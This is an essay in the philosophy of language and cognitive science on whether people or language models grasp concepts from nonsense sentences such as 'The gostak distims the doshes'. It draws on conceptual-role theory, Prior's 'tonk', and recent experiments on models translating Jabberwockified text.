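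Evans's generality constraint is only a necessary condition for having a thought, so meeting it does not prove that there is a thought behind the words. Evans conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that people's thinking only approximately meets. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for his strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. The nonsense word "zawk" fails even a very weak version, because a reader doesn't know whether to write "a zawk", "to zawk" or "very zawk".

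### What the gostak sentence licenses

Peacocke's treatment of "and" belongs to a wider approach that identifies the meaning of a word or thought with its role in an agent's perception, thought and decision-making (Block 1997, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*). That role includes the effects the word or thought would have had in other circumstances. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* traces the approach to Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. Sellars recognised moves from perception into language, as when someone sees a tomato and says "That's red", moves from one sentence to another, and moves from language to action.

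In an earlier paper, Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, asked what makes "cat" meaningful when the nonword "glurg" is not. Conceptual roles give a natural answer. "Cat" takes part in countless inferences, and "glurg" takes part in none. "Zawk" on its own is in the same position as "glurg". "Gostak" is a harder case, because it occurs in a sentence, and a reader who accepts the sentence can infer quite a lot:

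- There is a gostak.
- There is more than one dosh.
- Something distims the doshes.
- Doshes can be distimmed.
- If the doshes are galloons, the gostak distims some galloons.

Ingraham drew the last of these inferences himself and remarked that people often keep reasoning this way. The question is whether they amount to a thin concept of a gostak or only to knowledge of English grammar.

If "kettle", "heats" and "cups" replace the nonwords "gostak", "distims" and "doshes", every inference on the list still works. The same is true of any singular noun, transitive verb and plural noun that make sense together. The inferences therefore depend on the sentence's form, and "gostak" contributes only the fact that it is a singular noun.

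Asking for definitions does not help. In a dialogue in *By Definition* (1998), the gostak is what distims the doshes, distimming is what the gostak does to the doshes, and the doshes are what the gostak distims. Yet circular definitions do not by themselves make words meaningless. Block points out that nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" except in terms of one another. Physics students learn them together by using them to solve problems about falling stones and colliding carts. These problems connect the Newtonian terms at many points to things that people can observe and measure, while the gostak terms have no such connections.

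A device due to the philosopher Frank Ramsey shows how little the circle says. Replace each unknown word with a variable, and claim only that something fits. The gostak sentence becomes:

There are an object *x*, a relation *R* and some objects *Y* such that *x* stands in *R* to each of the *Y*s.

"The gostak distims the doshes" can be true of almost any collection of things. Suppose a world contains only three objects, one gostak and two doshes. There are nine ordered pairs of objects, counting pairs of an object with itself. A relation can hold for any selection of these pairs, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible relations. The sentence is true if distimming includes the two pairs that run from the gostak to the doshes. Distimming may or may not include each of the other seven pairs, which leaves 2⁷, or 128, relations and rules out three-quarters of the possibilities. But the number is 128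 whichever object is the gostak, so the sentence gives no reason to pick one object over another as the gostak.

A defender of the thin concept can reply that concepts often start thin and grow. If the next sentence is "Each morning the gostak distims the doshes before it eats breakfast", readers learn that a gostak eats. After a page of such sentences they might well have a usable concept, and experiments have measured how much meaning grammar and real words can supply. But the added meaning comes from "morning", "eats" and "breakfast", which already had meanings. The gostak sentence alone gives readers only knowledge of grammar.

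Many supporters of conceptual-role theories would require more than inferences between sentences. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that a different chemical, XYZ, takes the place of water. People on the two planets make the same inferences with the word "water" but arguably mean different things by it. Some theorists respond by dividing meaning into an internal factor, the word's role in the thinker's head, and an external factor, which connects the word with the world. Others keep a single role but extend it to include things in the thinker's surroundings. The word "gostak" has a very small internal role and no external connection.

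### Rules without a meaning

If a clear role in inference were enough for a concept, anyone could create a concept by laying down rules. Arthur Prior tested this in 1960 by inventing a connective, "tonk", which joins two sentences and has two rules:

- From *A*, infer "*A* tonk *B*".
- From "*A* tonk *B*", infer *B*.

Each rule looks harmless by itself, since "or" has a rule like the one that introduces "tonk", and "and" has a rule like the one that removes it. But together they let us infer any sentence from any other. For example, from "Snow is white" we can infer "Snow is white tonk the Moon is made of cheese", and from that we can infer "The Moon is made of cheese".

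The two rules for "tonk" cannot both preserve truth. Suppose *A* is true and *B* is false. One rule lets us infer "*A* tonk *B*" from *A*, so to preserve truth, "*A* tonk *B*" must be true. The other lets us infer *B* from "*A* tonk *B*", so "*A* tonk *B*" must be false. A short computer program could apply both rules without error, but it is hard to see what thought a tonk sentence would express. Following the rules for a word perfectly is therefore not enough to have a concept of what it means.

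Tonk also weakens Camp's step from inferences to truth conditions. Tonk sentences have clear inferences, but no ordinary truth conditions fit them. Camp's own examples have a better claim to truth conditions because their words already have meanings, but their inferences alone do not establish those conditions.

Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that only some sets of rules define a connective. Adding the new word must extend the language conservatively, meaning that it must not create new inferences among sentences that do not contain the word. "And" passes because someone who combines *p* and *q* and then separates them is left with only *p* and *q*. "Tonk" fails because it allows a new inference from the sentence about snow to the one about cheese, and neither sentence contains "tonk".

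The result depends on how the rest of the language works. As Romero Rodríguez explains, "tonk" causes trouble where inferences can be chained, so that if *A* leads to *C* and *C* leads to *B*, then *A* leads to *B*. Belnap observed that its rules could be compatible with other notions of consequence. Against the consensus, *Talking with Tonkers* argues that Prior's example does not refute the view that any rules can determine a meaning and that such rules are automatically valid. But people do chain inferences, and a community that adopted "tonk" and kept doing so could prove anything. It is reasonable to accept Belnap's restriction in order to keep the role theory of logical words.

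"Gostak" passes Belnap's test for the wrong reason. Accepting the gostak sentence leads to no troublesome conclusions about snow or the Moon because it leads to almost no conclusions at all. Belnap also required the rules to fit only one connective, and "gostak" fails this requirement. Suppose "and*" has the same rules as "and". From "*p* and *q*" one can infer *p* and *q* separately, and from those "*p* and* *q*". The same steps work in reverse, so the two words are interchangeable. But if someone adds that the plimmet distims the doshes, a reader cannot tell whether a plimmet is the same sort of thing as a gostak.

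This further requirement is too strict for ordinary nouns if only inferences between sentences count. Many people would draw much the same conclusions from "There is an elm in the garden" as from "There is a beech in the garden". Something else must distinguish the two words when these people use them.

### Borrowing a concept

Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still referred to elms when he said "elm", because other people can tell the two trees apart and he used the word as they do. He called this a division of linguistic labour.

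Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis in his ankles for years and tells his doctor that it has now spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argued that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, even though he misunderstood the word. If he had grown up in a community that also used "arthritis" for such pains in the thigh, the same words would have expressed a different, true belief. Burge concluded that what the patient thinks depends partly on how his community uses the word.

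If Putnam and Burge are right, a thinker can have a concept without being able to sort its instances or draw all the right inferences. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, describes how this might work in the mind. A girl called Lisa, who thinks that "Sun" names a single object, hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. She trusts him but lacks the concept she would need to believe exactly what he said. She can still believe that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by the word. Sperber compares this to putting quotation marks inside a thought, which lets Lisa think about the concept of a sun before she is able to use it.

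Someone who hears about "suns" can work out that they are probably something like the Sun and that there are a lot of them, so she is not just parroting. Children often learn this way. *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, published in Cognition and Culture, gives the example of a child who hears about negative numbers for the first time. The child knows that people write them with a minus sign and use them in arithmetic, and takes the teacher's word for the rest.

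Unlike Sperber, François Recanati holds that the half-understood part of such a thought has a definite content, and that accepting it is not a different kind of believing. On his view, Lisa could have a deferential concept with the same content as the teacher's word, even though she couldn't explain it. Both his explanation and Sperber's require that the teacher mean something by the word.

There is no such teacher for "gostak". Ingraham wrote that neither he nor his readers knew what the sentence meant. *By Definition* describes how its writer heard the sentence from his father, as a joke or an oddity, and notes that a 1930 short story by Miles J. Breuer had made it popular among science fiction readers. Everyone in that chain passed on the same words, defined only in terms of one another. Deferring to earlier speakers can give someone a meaning only if one of those speakers had it, and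 "zawk" has no earlier speakers to defer to.

A reader can still think about "whatever 'gostak' means" and reason with that thought, for example by concluding that if the word means nothing, nobody has ever seen a gostak. But the thought is made up of the concept of a word and the concept of meaning. Similarly, if there was no lottery in 1897, people can understand the description "the winner of the 1897 lottery" even though it refers to nobody. Erickson (2012), in *On Utterance Interpretation and Metalinguistic-Semantic Competence*, distinguishes concepts of words from the concepts that words express. A reader of the gostak sentence can have a concept of the word "gostak" without having a concept that the word expresses.

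Deference can work for strings that only look like nonsense. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced "Netherlands" with "Splud", they knew what "Splud" stood for, so a reader could use it to mean whatever they meant. A person who types "zawk" into a chat window may also have a private meaning for it, perhaps the name of a pet. If so, it makes sense to ask what they mean, because they can answer.

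It is less clear that a language model can defer. Lisa trusts her teacher and intends to use the word as he does. A model's use of "elm" depends on text by people who knew elms, but that doesn't mean the model intends to use the word as they did. If it has no such intention, it can't borrow concepts in the way Lisa does. This makes no difference for the gostak, since there is no concept to borrow.

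### From an embedding to a concept

Researchers can find numbers inside a language model that change when it receives "gostak". Concluding from this that the model has a concept of a gostak requires several more steps.

Having an embedding is the least demanding state. A language model produces embeddings for every string, even random characters, so their presence shows only that the model received the input.

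A state carries information about a fact if knowing the state helps to predict the fact. The rings of a tree carry information about its age in this sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the words in a test are real and half are nonwords. Before looking inside the model, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about each word, as with a coin toss. Suppose also that a simple program, reading only the model's internal numbers, classifies 90% of the real words and 90% of the nonwords correctly. The remaining uncertainty, in bits, is

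−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

so the program's answer carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the word is real. The model's internal numbers must carry at least that much, since the answer comes from them.

But carrying information only requires correlation, and a correlation cannot be wrong. If a drought leaves a tree with a missing ring, a person who counts the rings may get its age wrong, but the rings themselves are not wrong about anything. Information can also be present without being used. A program might detect from the model's internal numbers that "gostak" is a nonword, even though the information does not affect the model's reply.

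A representation can be wrong. When a spell-checker underlines "gostak", it marks the word as a misspelling. When it underlines a correctly spelled surname, it makes a mistake, because its designers meant the underline to mark misspellings and users rely on it for that. No designer decided what the numbers in a language model's internal state should stand for, so it is harder to say what would count as an error there.

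Block discusses the general difficulty, for conceptual roles, of telling a mistake in applying one concept from the correct use of another. People sometimes mistake coyotes for dogs. Something has to make this an error in applying "dog" rather than a correct use of a word that covers dogs and some coyotes. Saul Kripke raised the same problem about arithmetic. Someone who answers that 57 + 65 is 5 may have made a mistake in addition, or may be correctly using "+" for a function that matches addition everywhere else. Knowing how the person would correct the answer does not obviously help, since the corrections might also be the same in both cases.

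Suppose some state in a model becomes active for "gostak" and also for *ontbijtspek*, the real Dutch word for breakfast bacon. If the state represents nonwords, its activity for *ontbijtspek* is an error, but if it represents words that are rare in English text, it is correct in both cases. The activity alone doesn't show which description is right. Researchers can learn more by changing the state and observing what the model does next, because that shows how the model uses it. Causal and evolutionary theories of content offer further ways to choose between the descriptions.

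Having a concept requires more than representing something. The spell-checker represents words as misspelled, but it can only underline them. It can't infer that someone who typed the word may have been in a hurry, or wonder whether a word that is misspelled in English could be correct in Dutch. A thinker with the concept of a nonword can use it in many thoughts. The thinker can sort unfamiliar strings, conclude that a good dictionary will not list "gostak", suppose that "squawk" had been a nonword, and understand the claim that every nonword was invented by someone. A state that only triggers the reply "That isn't a word" may represent something, but it is too isolated to meet the generality constraint, so it is not a concept.

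The same steps apply to the string itself. A model's internal numbers may carry information about how many letters "gostak" has, even if the model doesn't use it. If the model uses that information to count the letters, it plausibly represents the word's length, even if it sometimes miscounts. If it can also compare the word's length with the lengths of other words, infer whether it would fit in a crossword, and say how the answer would change with an extra letter, it meets the requirements for having a concept of the string.

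To have a concept of the string's being nonsense, a thinker also needs some concept of meaning. It must be able to infer from "'gostak' means nothing in English" that "The gostak is asleep" doesn't say anything true or false, and to stop drawing that inference if someone gives the word a meaning. A thinker might need to understand less if it can defer to experts, as people often do when they use terms such as "ungrammatical" and leave the details to linguists. But it would still need to understand something about nonsense, as Lisa understood something about suns.

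The table applies the three accounts to a person or a model given "The gostak distims the doshes" or just "zawk", where neither string is a disguised version of real text or has a private meaning.

| Account | A concept of what it means | A concept of the string | A concept of its being nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | No. There are no instances to sort, and recombining the words yields no thoughts. | Yes, if the thinker can recognise the string, reason about its parts and compare it with other strings. | Yes, if the thinker can sort nonsense from sense and use the distinction in new thoughts. |
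| Inferential role | No. "Gostak" has only the role of a singular noun, and "zawk" has none. | Yes, if facts about its spelling or word order lead to the right conclusions. | Yes, if "means nothing" leads to the right conclusions, such as that the sentence is neither true nor false. |
| Deference | No. Nobody knows a meaning that the thinker could borrow. | Yes, if the thinker can defer; "whatever this word means" already contains a concept of the word. | Yes, if the thinker can defer and partly understands what nonsense is. |

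## How much meaning grammar and small words supply

A single sentence such as "The gostak distims the doshes" could describe almost anything. A page of such sentences could describe far less, because all the word endings, small words and numbers have to fit one story. In January 2026, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas published examples of language models translating such passages into plausible English. A month later, in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested this ability on 150 passages.

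The models recovered more than most people would expect, but whether this suggests they have concepts of the nonwords depends on how they did it. A model might work out what each nonword means and build the text up from there, which would suggest it has something like a concept for each one. Or it might guess the whole text from its grammar and small words, and only then assign meanings to the nonwords.

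### Disguising a text

Lupyan and Yang wrote a program that splits each content word into its dictionary form and its suffix, replaces the dictionary form with a nonword and puts the suffix back. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". The program left the frame of the text unchanged: the articles, pronouns, prepositions, most auxiliary verbs, word order, punctuation, capital letters and numerals.

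The nonwords came from a database that psychologists use, and Lupyan and Yang chose ones that resemble few real words. Within a passage, each nonword replaced the same word throughout. The pairing was random, so a nonword's length and sound give no clue to its meaning, and the same nonword can stand for different things in different texts. "Staught" replaced "United" in a passage about American law and described a chair in a piece of unpublished prose. In that piece, "zawk" stood for "chair". A model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". It could do this only when given the surrounding sentences, which were just as heavily disguised.

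The 150 passages came from podcast transcripts, screenplays and fiction, with 50 from each. The main results come from GPT-5.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In the prompt, the researchers explained that nonsense words had replaced the open-class English words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and asked for a translation into regular English. They also told the model to ignore any resemblance to real words, and to make specific guesses instead of writing "something" or "someone". Afterwards they asked for a one-word translation of each nonword.

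### What the scores mean

To score a translation, Lupyan and Yang computed an embedding for it and another for the original text, and measured how similar the two were. The usual measure for two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Real embeddings have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. As vectors, both lists have length 5, so dividing by 5 × 5 gives a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Identical lists score 1, and perpendicular ones, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), score 0.

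Two unrelated podcasts have a lot in common, so a bland translation could score well above 0 without recovering anything. Lupyan and Yang therefore also compared each translation with a randomly chosen original from the same genre. These mismatched pairs had an average similarity of 0.43. The translations averaged 0.59 with their own originals, ranging from 0.34 to 0.99. The difference is much too large to be luck, but the average translation was only 28% of the way from 0.43 to a perfect 1.

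One example illustrates these numbers. The original sentence describes a sunny hillside pasture where an old mare moves about and nips at the grass. When the model had only the nonsense version of this sentence, it wrote about a woman pacing and shouting in a small room, which scored 0.37. When it had more of the passage, it wrote about a young person playing and running about by a path. This scored 0.64, above the average for the main test, although the mare, the pasture and the grass were missing.

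Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that the measure is reliable only below 0.30 and above 0.70. Between those scores, a translation with the right gist but wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist but a few correct details, though they found the second kind rarer. The average of 0.59 falls in this middle range, as do almost all the other averages in their paper.

The measure may also give too little weight to who did what to whom. Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA no* (2026) reports on a study by James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki of eight language models. All eight tended to rate sentences with swapped roles, such as who bites and who is bitten, as more alike than people did. If OpenAI's embedding model has the same tendency, a translation that reversed the roles would score too high.

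### Texts the model had seen

Some of the best translations probably owe a lot to memory. The model's translation of a passage from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99 and correctly gave the narrator's family name as Pirrip. Grammar could not reveal that name, so the model must have recognised the novel from the garbled passage.

To find out how much memory contributed, Lupyan and Yang made nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The familiar passages averaged 0.69 and the new ones 0.61. The difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real advantage of that size. The test does show that a model can score well on a text it has never seen, since one disguised essay scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same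 topic scored 0.54.

The essay that scored 0.92 was about a film, and the translation correctly named its main character, Chow. Like "Pirrip", that name can't have come from the grammar. The essay was new to the model but the film presumably was not, so a text absent from the training data can still be about a subject the model has read a lot about.

Success also depends on the kind of model. According to Lupyan and Yang, base models cannot do the task, instruction-tuned models without reasoning do it badly, and only reasoning models succeed. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1. The paper reports this comparison only briefly, and the only base model it lists, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, is fairly small. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of training and size, and it is too early to conclude that reasoning training explains the difference.

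### From a frame to a likely text

Lupyan and Yang describe the process as constraint satisfaction, in which many weak clues together narrow down the possibilities. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the idea exact. For a candidate text *T* and a frame *F*,

P(*T* | *F*) = P(*F* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*F*)

The program always turns the same text into the same frame, so P(*F* | *T*) is 1 if the text fits the frame and 0 if it does not. The best guess is therefore the text with the highest P(*T*) among those that fit, which is the most probable English text that fits the frame. A language model has learned to assign probabilities to English text, so its training has already given it much of what it needs to make this guess.

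Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced words with nonsense in a snippet about a player called Smith from the sports network ESPN. They tested it on the day ESPN published it, so no model could have trained on it. One part became "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro translated this as "in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which almost exactly matches the original.

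The table shows the inference with invented figures. The second column is each topic's share of all texts, and the third is the chance that a text on that topic contains a phrase of this form with numbers like these. The fourth column is the product of those two, and the last is each product divided by the sum of the products.

| Topic | Share of texts | Chance of such a phrase | Product | Probability given the phrase |
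|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00002 | 91.4% |
| Other sports | 8% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000008 | 3.7% |
| Business | 20% | 1 in 200,000 | 0.000001 | 4.6% |
| Everything else | 70% | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.00000007 | 0.3% |

One phrase raises the probability that the text is about American football from 2% to about 91%, and nearly all of that increase comes from the numbers in the phrase. Without them, "He dwoiseed plonges for spelchs" could come from a text about almost anything. If such phrases were equally common in every topic, the probability of football would stay at 2%.

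Once the model has guessed that the topic is football, it can easily guess what the nonwords mean. A player who has 88 of one thing for 884 of another has probably caught 88 passes and gained 884 yards. The model could guess the topic without first having any idea of what a "plonge" was.

The same reasoning explains the mistakes. The original mentioned the Steelers and the Dolphins, and the translation had the Giants and the Eagles. The National Football League has 32 teams, so if the frame fitted all of them equally well, a guess at both names would be right one time in 992 (32 × 31). But the model also missed a clue that was in the frame. The original warned readers not to let one great season make them forget seven years of "relative mediocrity". The translation turned these into seasons of "steady growth", although the surviving "but" signalled a contrast.

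Lupyan and Yang tested how much different parts of the frame contribute by removing them. When they put everything in lower case and deleted the numerals, the scores fell reliably, and the model no longer recovered the passage from *Great Expectations* almost perfectly. Removing auxiliary verbs, prepositions or most of the punctuation also lowered the scores. Passages with a higher proportion of small words were easier to translate. Spoken transcripts were harder to translate than fiction and screenplays, and neither their smaller vocabulary nor their lower proportion of content words explained the difference.

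Grammar helps with some words much more than others. The ten that GPT-5.1 translated best were "thank", "matter", "think", "know", "talk", "guess", "want", "tell", "speak" and "able". Nouns were among the hardest. Most of the ten are verbs of thinking and speaking, which have distinctive grammar. For example, people can "think that" something is so or "tell someone that" it is so, but "kick" can't be used this way. Children seem to need these clues as well, since an observer will rarely guess the word "think" from watching someone think, but will readily guess "jump" from watching someone jump. Part of the pattern is due to frequency, because these words are very common and the model found common words easier in general.

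Bayes' theorem describes the best guess but not how to find it. With 100 content words missing and only ten plausible candidates for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts, so no model can check them all. A reasoning model can write down a possible topic, test it against later sentences and revise it, which may be why reasoning models do better. Lupyan and Yang say they have only "the vaguest outlines" of the mechanism. They don't know whether models identify the genre and topic first and then fill in the words, or put together small pieces of grammar until a topic emerges.

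### When every content word is "BLANK"

A nonword gives a reader some information even if its spelling is random. If "phlaint" occurs seven times in a passage, the same word belongs in all seven places. A capital letter in the middle of a sentence suggests a name. To remove these clues, Lupyan and Yang replaced every content word with the same string, "BLANK", and kept the suffixes. The passage about American law then began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK".

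Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless translated this passage as an explanation of how federal law in the United States overrides state law. The original then discussed a Massachusetts law about labels on hearing aids, which became a Massachusetts law about warnings on cigarette packages in the translation. Nothing in the frame points to Massachusetts, so the model must have taken that from its training. The model may have seen the passage before, since it comes from the supplementary material of a published paper. But Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report that no model ever recovered the hearing aids, so the models were probably reconstructing a likely passage instead of reciting this one.

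Across the 150 passages, Lupyan and Yang found no statistically significant difference between the scores with "BLANK" and the scores with nonwords, so on this measure the nonwords gave no detectable help on average.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the model has to work out each nonword first. If the translation depended on concepts of "phlaint", "strith" and the rest, it should have got much worse without them. A concept of "BLANK" can't have taken their place, because the same string stands for "law", "label" and dozens of other words. In Lupyan and Yang's example, "my BLANK and I", the missing word was "wife". Models consistently filled the gap with "partner" or "spouse", but in a disguised passage about dog training they also suggested "dog". The guess changed with the passage even though the string was the same, so most of what the models recovered seems to have come from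 the frame and from their knowledge of the world.

But an average can hide differences between texts. Scores varied more with "BLANK" than with nonwords, with some texts becoming impossible to recover and others coming out much better. Suppose four passages score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 with nonwords, and 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.85 with "BLANK" (these figures are invented). Both sets average 0.6, yet the nonwords helped with the first two passages and hurt with the last two. Nonwords might hurt because they break up into odd tokens that interfere with the model's processing, though nobody has tested this. They might also help with details while making the gist slightly harder to find, and a measure that can't separate gist from detail in the middle range would not show it.

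There is also some direct evidence that the model gathers information about individual nonwords. In the standard condition, it translated a nonword slightly better if the nonword occurred several times in the passage, even after Lupyan and Yang allowed for how common the original word was. The passage with the chairs shows how repetition could help. Someone gets hold of a "zawk" and then does something "down", and later a man moves another "zawk" next to hers. Each sentence leaves many possibilities open, but few things fit them all as well as a chair.

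Even so, a model that guesses that "zawk" means "chair" connects an unfamiliar string with an English word it can already use, without forming a new concept. If it has a concept of a chair, it can now apply that concept to "zawk", but the guess doesn't give it the concept if it lacks one.

### Learning words by using them

Players of *The Gostak*, Carl Muckenhoupt's 2001 text adventure, have to do more than guess the original English. In a text adventure, players type commands such as "go north", and the program describes what happens. Here, both the commands and the descriptions are in "Gostakian", which has English grammar and mostly invented content words. If the program can't interpret a command, it replies, "That's not a dape I recognise."

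Muckenhoupt's words have meanings within the game because he wrote rules that determine what each command does. A player can therefore be right or wrong about what it means to distim something. Ingraham's original sentence had no such rules.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas let a language model play the game by itself. It first tried "Inspect glauds" and "Look glauds", and the program rejected both. When it tried "Vorl glauds", the program prompted it to choose among five glauds. Later it typed "Distim gitch", and the program replied that the model had distimmed one. After ten minutes the model offered definitions of fourteen words. It defined "dape" as a recognised or valid command, which fits the program's error message very well, and "gostak" as the character the player controls.

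Other definitions were much less specific. The model described "frike" as an action apparently related to interacting with gitches, and "distim" as activating or interacting with objects. A reader could infer most of that from the grammar alone. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call the meanings "roughly correct", but they report a single session without a score. The model may also have seen fan-compiled Gostakian dictionaries in training, and nothing earlier in the published log explains why it tried "vorl". However, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas found that models without web access could not translate Gostakian at all until they had played the game.

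The game is better evidence about individual nonwords than the translations are, because the model has to use the words. In the game, a wrong guess about "vorl" leads to an error message, while in the translations a wrong guess about "plonge" has no consequences. If a concept is its inferential role, a player who learns what follows from vorling something has begun to acquire a concept of vorling. Ten minutes of play produced the beginnings of a concept for "dape" but very little for "frike".

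Models can also classify a new word from a few sentences of context. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash made-up verbs with short introductory contexts and asked whether each verb was about transferring something to someone or about moving along with them. Each model got all 20 verbs of both kinds right. Guessing would get 20 right about once in a million attempts. The models had clearly learned something about each verb, though knowing that a verb is about transfer isn't enough to tell whether it means giving, lending or selling.

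### Disguised English and real nonsense

The translation experiments never used nonsense, which limits what their results can show. The model had to recover the disguised words of an English text, which is closer to solving a puzzle than to understanding gibberish. "The gostak distims the doshes" has no hidden original, so even a perfect translator of disguised texts would have nothing to recover from it.

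The experiments do not show what a model would do with a page of nonwords that someone wrote with English grammar but did not base on an original text. Given the same prompt, the model would very likely still produce a fluent translation. That test would be easy to run and would show whether a model treats such a page differently from one based on an original.

The prompt also told the model that there was an English original, so the model didn't have to work this out. And because the prompt ruled out placeholders, a specific translation doesn't show that the model was confident in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose translations of the legal and football passages appear in the January paper, still hedged in some of the places where it had no good guess, writing "[a State]" and "[Name]". This doesn't undermine the finding that models extract information from the frame. Psychologists often make people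 guess too, because guesses can be better than chance even when people would prefer not to answer. But a forced guess is poor evidence of what a model would conclude if it were free to say that it couldn't tell.

The translation that turned the post about Dutch bacon into one about MSG got the subject wrong but kept the outline of the story, in which someone buys an unfamiliar product, tries it at home, and then finds conflicting advice about whether it is safe. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas find it astonishing that this much came through, and it is impressive. But if a person summarised an article about bacon as an article about MSG, nobody would say that they had understood what it was about. The model had found a role for "psive", the nonword that stood for the bacon, but the role was roughly that of a food product of doubtful safety, which many foods fit.

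Soon after the January paper appeared, Salvaggio made a broader criticism in *Unreasonable Effectiveness* (Cybernetic Forests; featured in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, 2026). Salvaggio argues that the meaning comes from the prompt, which a human wrote. The model transforms the text by filling a structure that the prompt has already set, and this is "a process of probabilities, not reason". Salvaggio therefore sees no need to suppose that the model thinks, and defends describing language models as "stochastic parrots", machines that produce words according to probabilities without grasping what they mean.

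The "BLANK" result supports part of this criticism, because it shows how much information remains in the structure a human wrote. But the prompt about football did not contain "receptions" or "yards", so the model had to supply them by combining the numbers with what it had learned about the sport. The contrast between probability and reason is also weak, because working out which explanation best fits the evidence is a standard case of good reasoning, and probability theory is the standard account of how to do it. Salvaggio's claim that success at the task doesn't show thought is stronger, since a system could fill gaps very well without a concept of what each gap means.

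Translation is a poor test of the parrot theory because the most probable text is usually also the right answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* tried to separate the two. The prompts described the rules of invented languages without giving any examples, and the rules often required output that would be very improbable in ordinary text. Models sometimes produced exactly the translation in the answer key. The paper presents this as evidence of abstraction from meaning, though not of understanding equivalent to a human's. The result is related but not a replication, since none of the texts were Jabberwockified.

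No independent group appears to have published a replication by early October 2026. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) cites the January paper to support a wider theory that people and language models both rely on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. It suggests that the best models do well because they have learned to form abstractions that suit the task, rather than because their representations are more abstract overall. The original experiments used only English, and grammar might supply more of the meaning in a language whose word endings carry more information.

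### What people get from the same clues

People also use grammar to guess what new words mean, starting in early childhood. In 1957 Roger Brown showed children aged three to five a picture of hands doing something to an unfamiliar material in a container. Children who heard about "sibbing" took the word to mean the action, those who heard about "a sib" took it to mean an object, and those who heard about "some sib" took it to mean the material. In 1990 Letitia Naigles showed two-year-olds two videos at once, one of someone causing something to happen and one of an action with no such effect. Hearing the new verb "gorping" with an object, as in "*A* is gorping *B*", led them to favor the causal video.

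Psychologists call this syntactic bootstrapping. *A rational model of syntactic bootstrapping* (Gauthier, Levy and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes it as using regular links between the meanings of words and the sentence structures they appear in. But these children had a lot of help. They could see what was going on, had only one new word to learn, and only had to choose between broad kinds of meaning.

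In *Rapid learning of word meanings from distributional and morpho-syntactic cues* (2019), De Luca and Lupyan had 32 adults read a children's story of about 600 words once, without pictures and with nonwords in place of all the content words. For each of nine nonwords, the readers then chose between three parts of speech, and then between three meanings. "Stronk" stood for "cricket", and 38% of the readers correctly chose "an insect". None of the people who had not read the story did.

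The contrast between 38% and 0% somewhat exaggerates how well readers did. Someone who guessed at random at both steps would be right one time in nine, or 11%. If all 36 people in the comparison group had guessed that way, there would be only about a 1 in 70 chance that none of them got it right. Something about "stronk", perhaps its resemblance to "strong", may have steered them away from the right answer, in which case 11% is a fairer baseline. The cricket is also the story's main character, and the word occurs sixteen times. Still, readers did better than the comparison group on the nine words overall, even when De Luca and Lupyan counted only the cases where people had chosen the right part of speech.

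A second experiment was less encouraging. The words to learn were rare English ones, such as "auscult", and people chose from nine possible meanings at once. They got the meaning right 69% of the time when the rest of the story was in ordinary English, and about 60% of the time when nonwords replaced 40% or 60% of the other content words. When nonwords replaced all of them, people were right 45% of the time, not reliably better than the 41% for people who had not read the story. A third experiment, which asked about the part of speech first, did find a benefit, with 50% correct against 39%. But the advantage was not reliable when De Luca and Lupyan looked only at cases where people had got the part of speech right. So adults can learn something from a story whose content words are all nonwords, but in these later experiments it may have been little more than whether a word was a noun or a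 verb.

Lupyan and Yang suspect that the gap between people and models is a matter of degree. One hint comes from a research assistant who read the disguised passage about federal law and said it gave him "Hammurabi code" vibes, correctly sensing that it was about law. Brain studies, however, suggest that people process grammar rather differently without content. In *Jabberwocky, the Beast that Tames the Beast?*, the linguist Ramchand discusses a brain-imaging study that could not reliably distinguish responses to Jabberwocky sentences from responses to lists of real words, and an experiment that found a similar result in the brain rhythms of Dutch speakers. Ramchand concludes that grammar needs real content to work on. Omer Preminger, commenting on the post, objects that people may use grammar even to decide whether a string like "malvite" is a word, so comparing the imaging study's conditions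 cannot isolate grammar.

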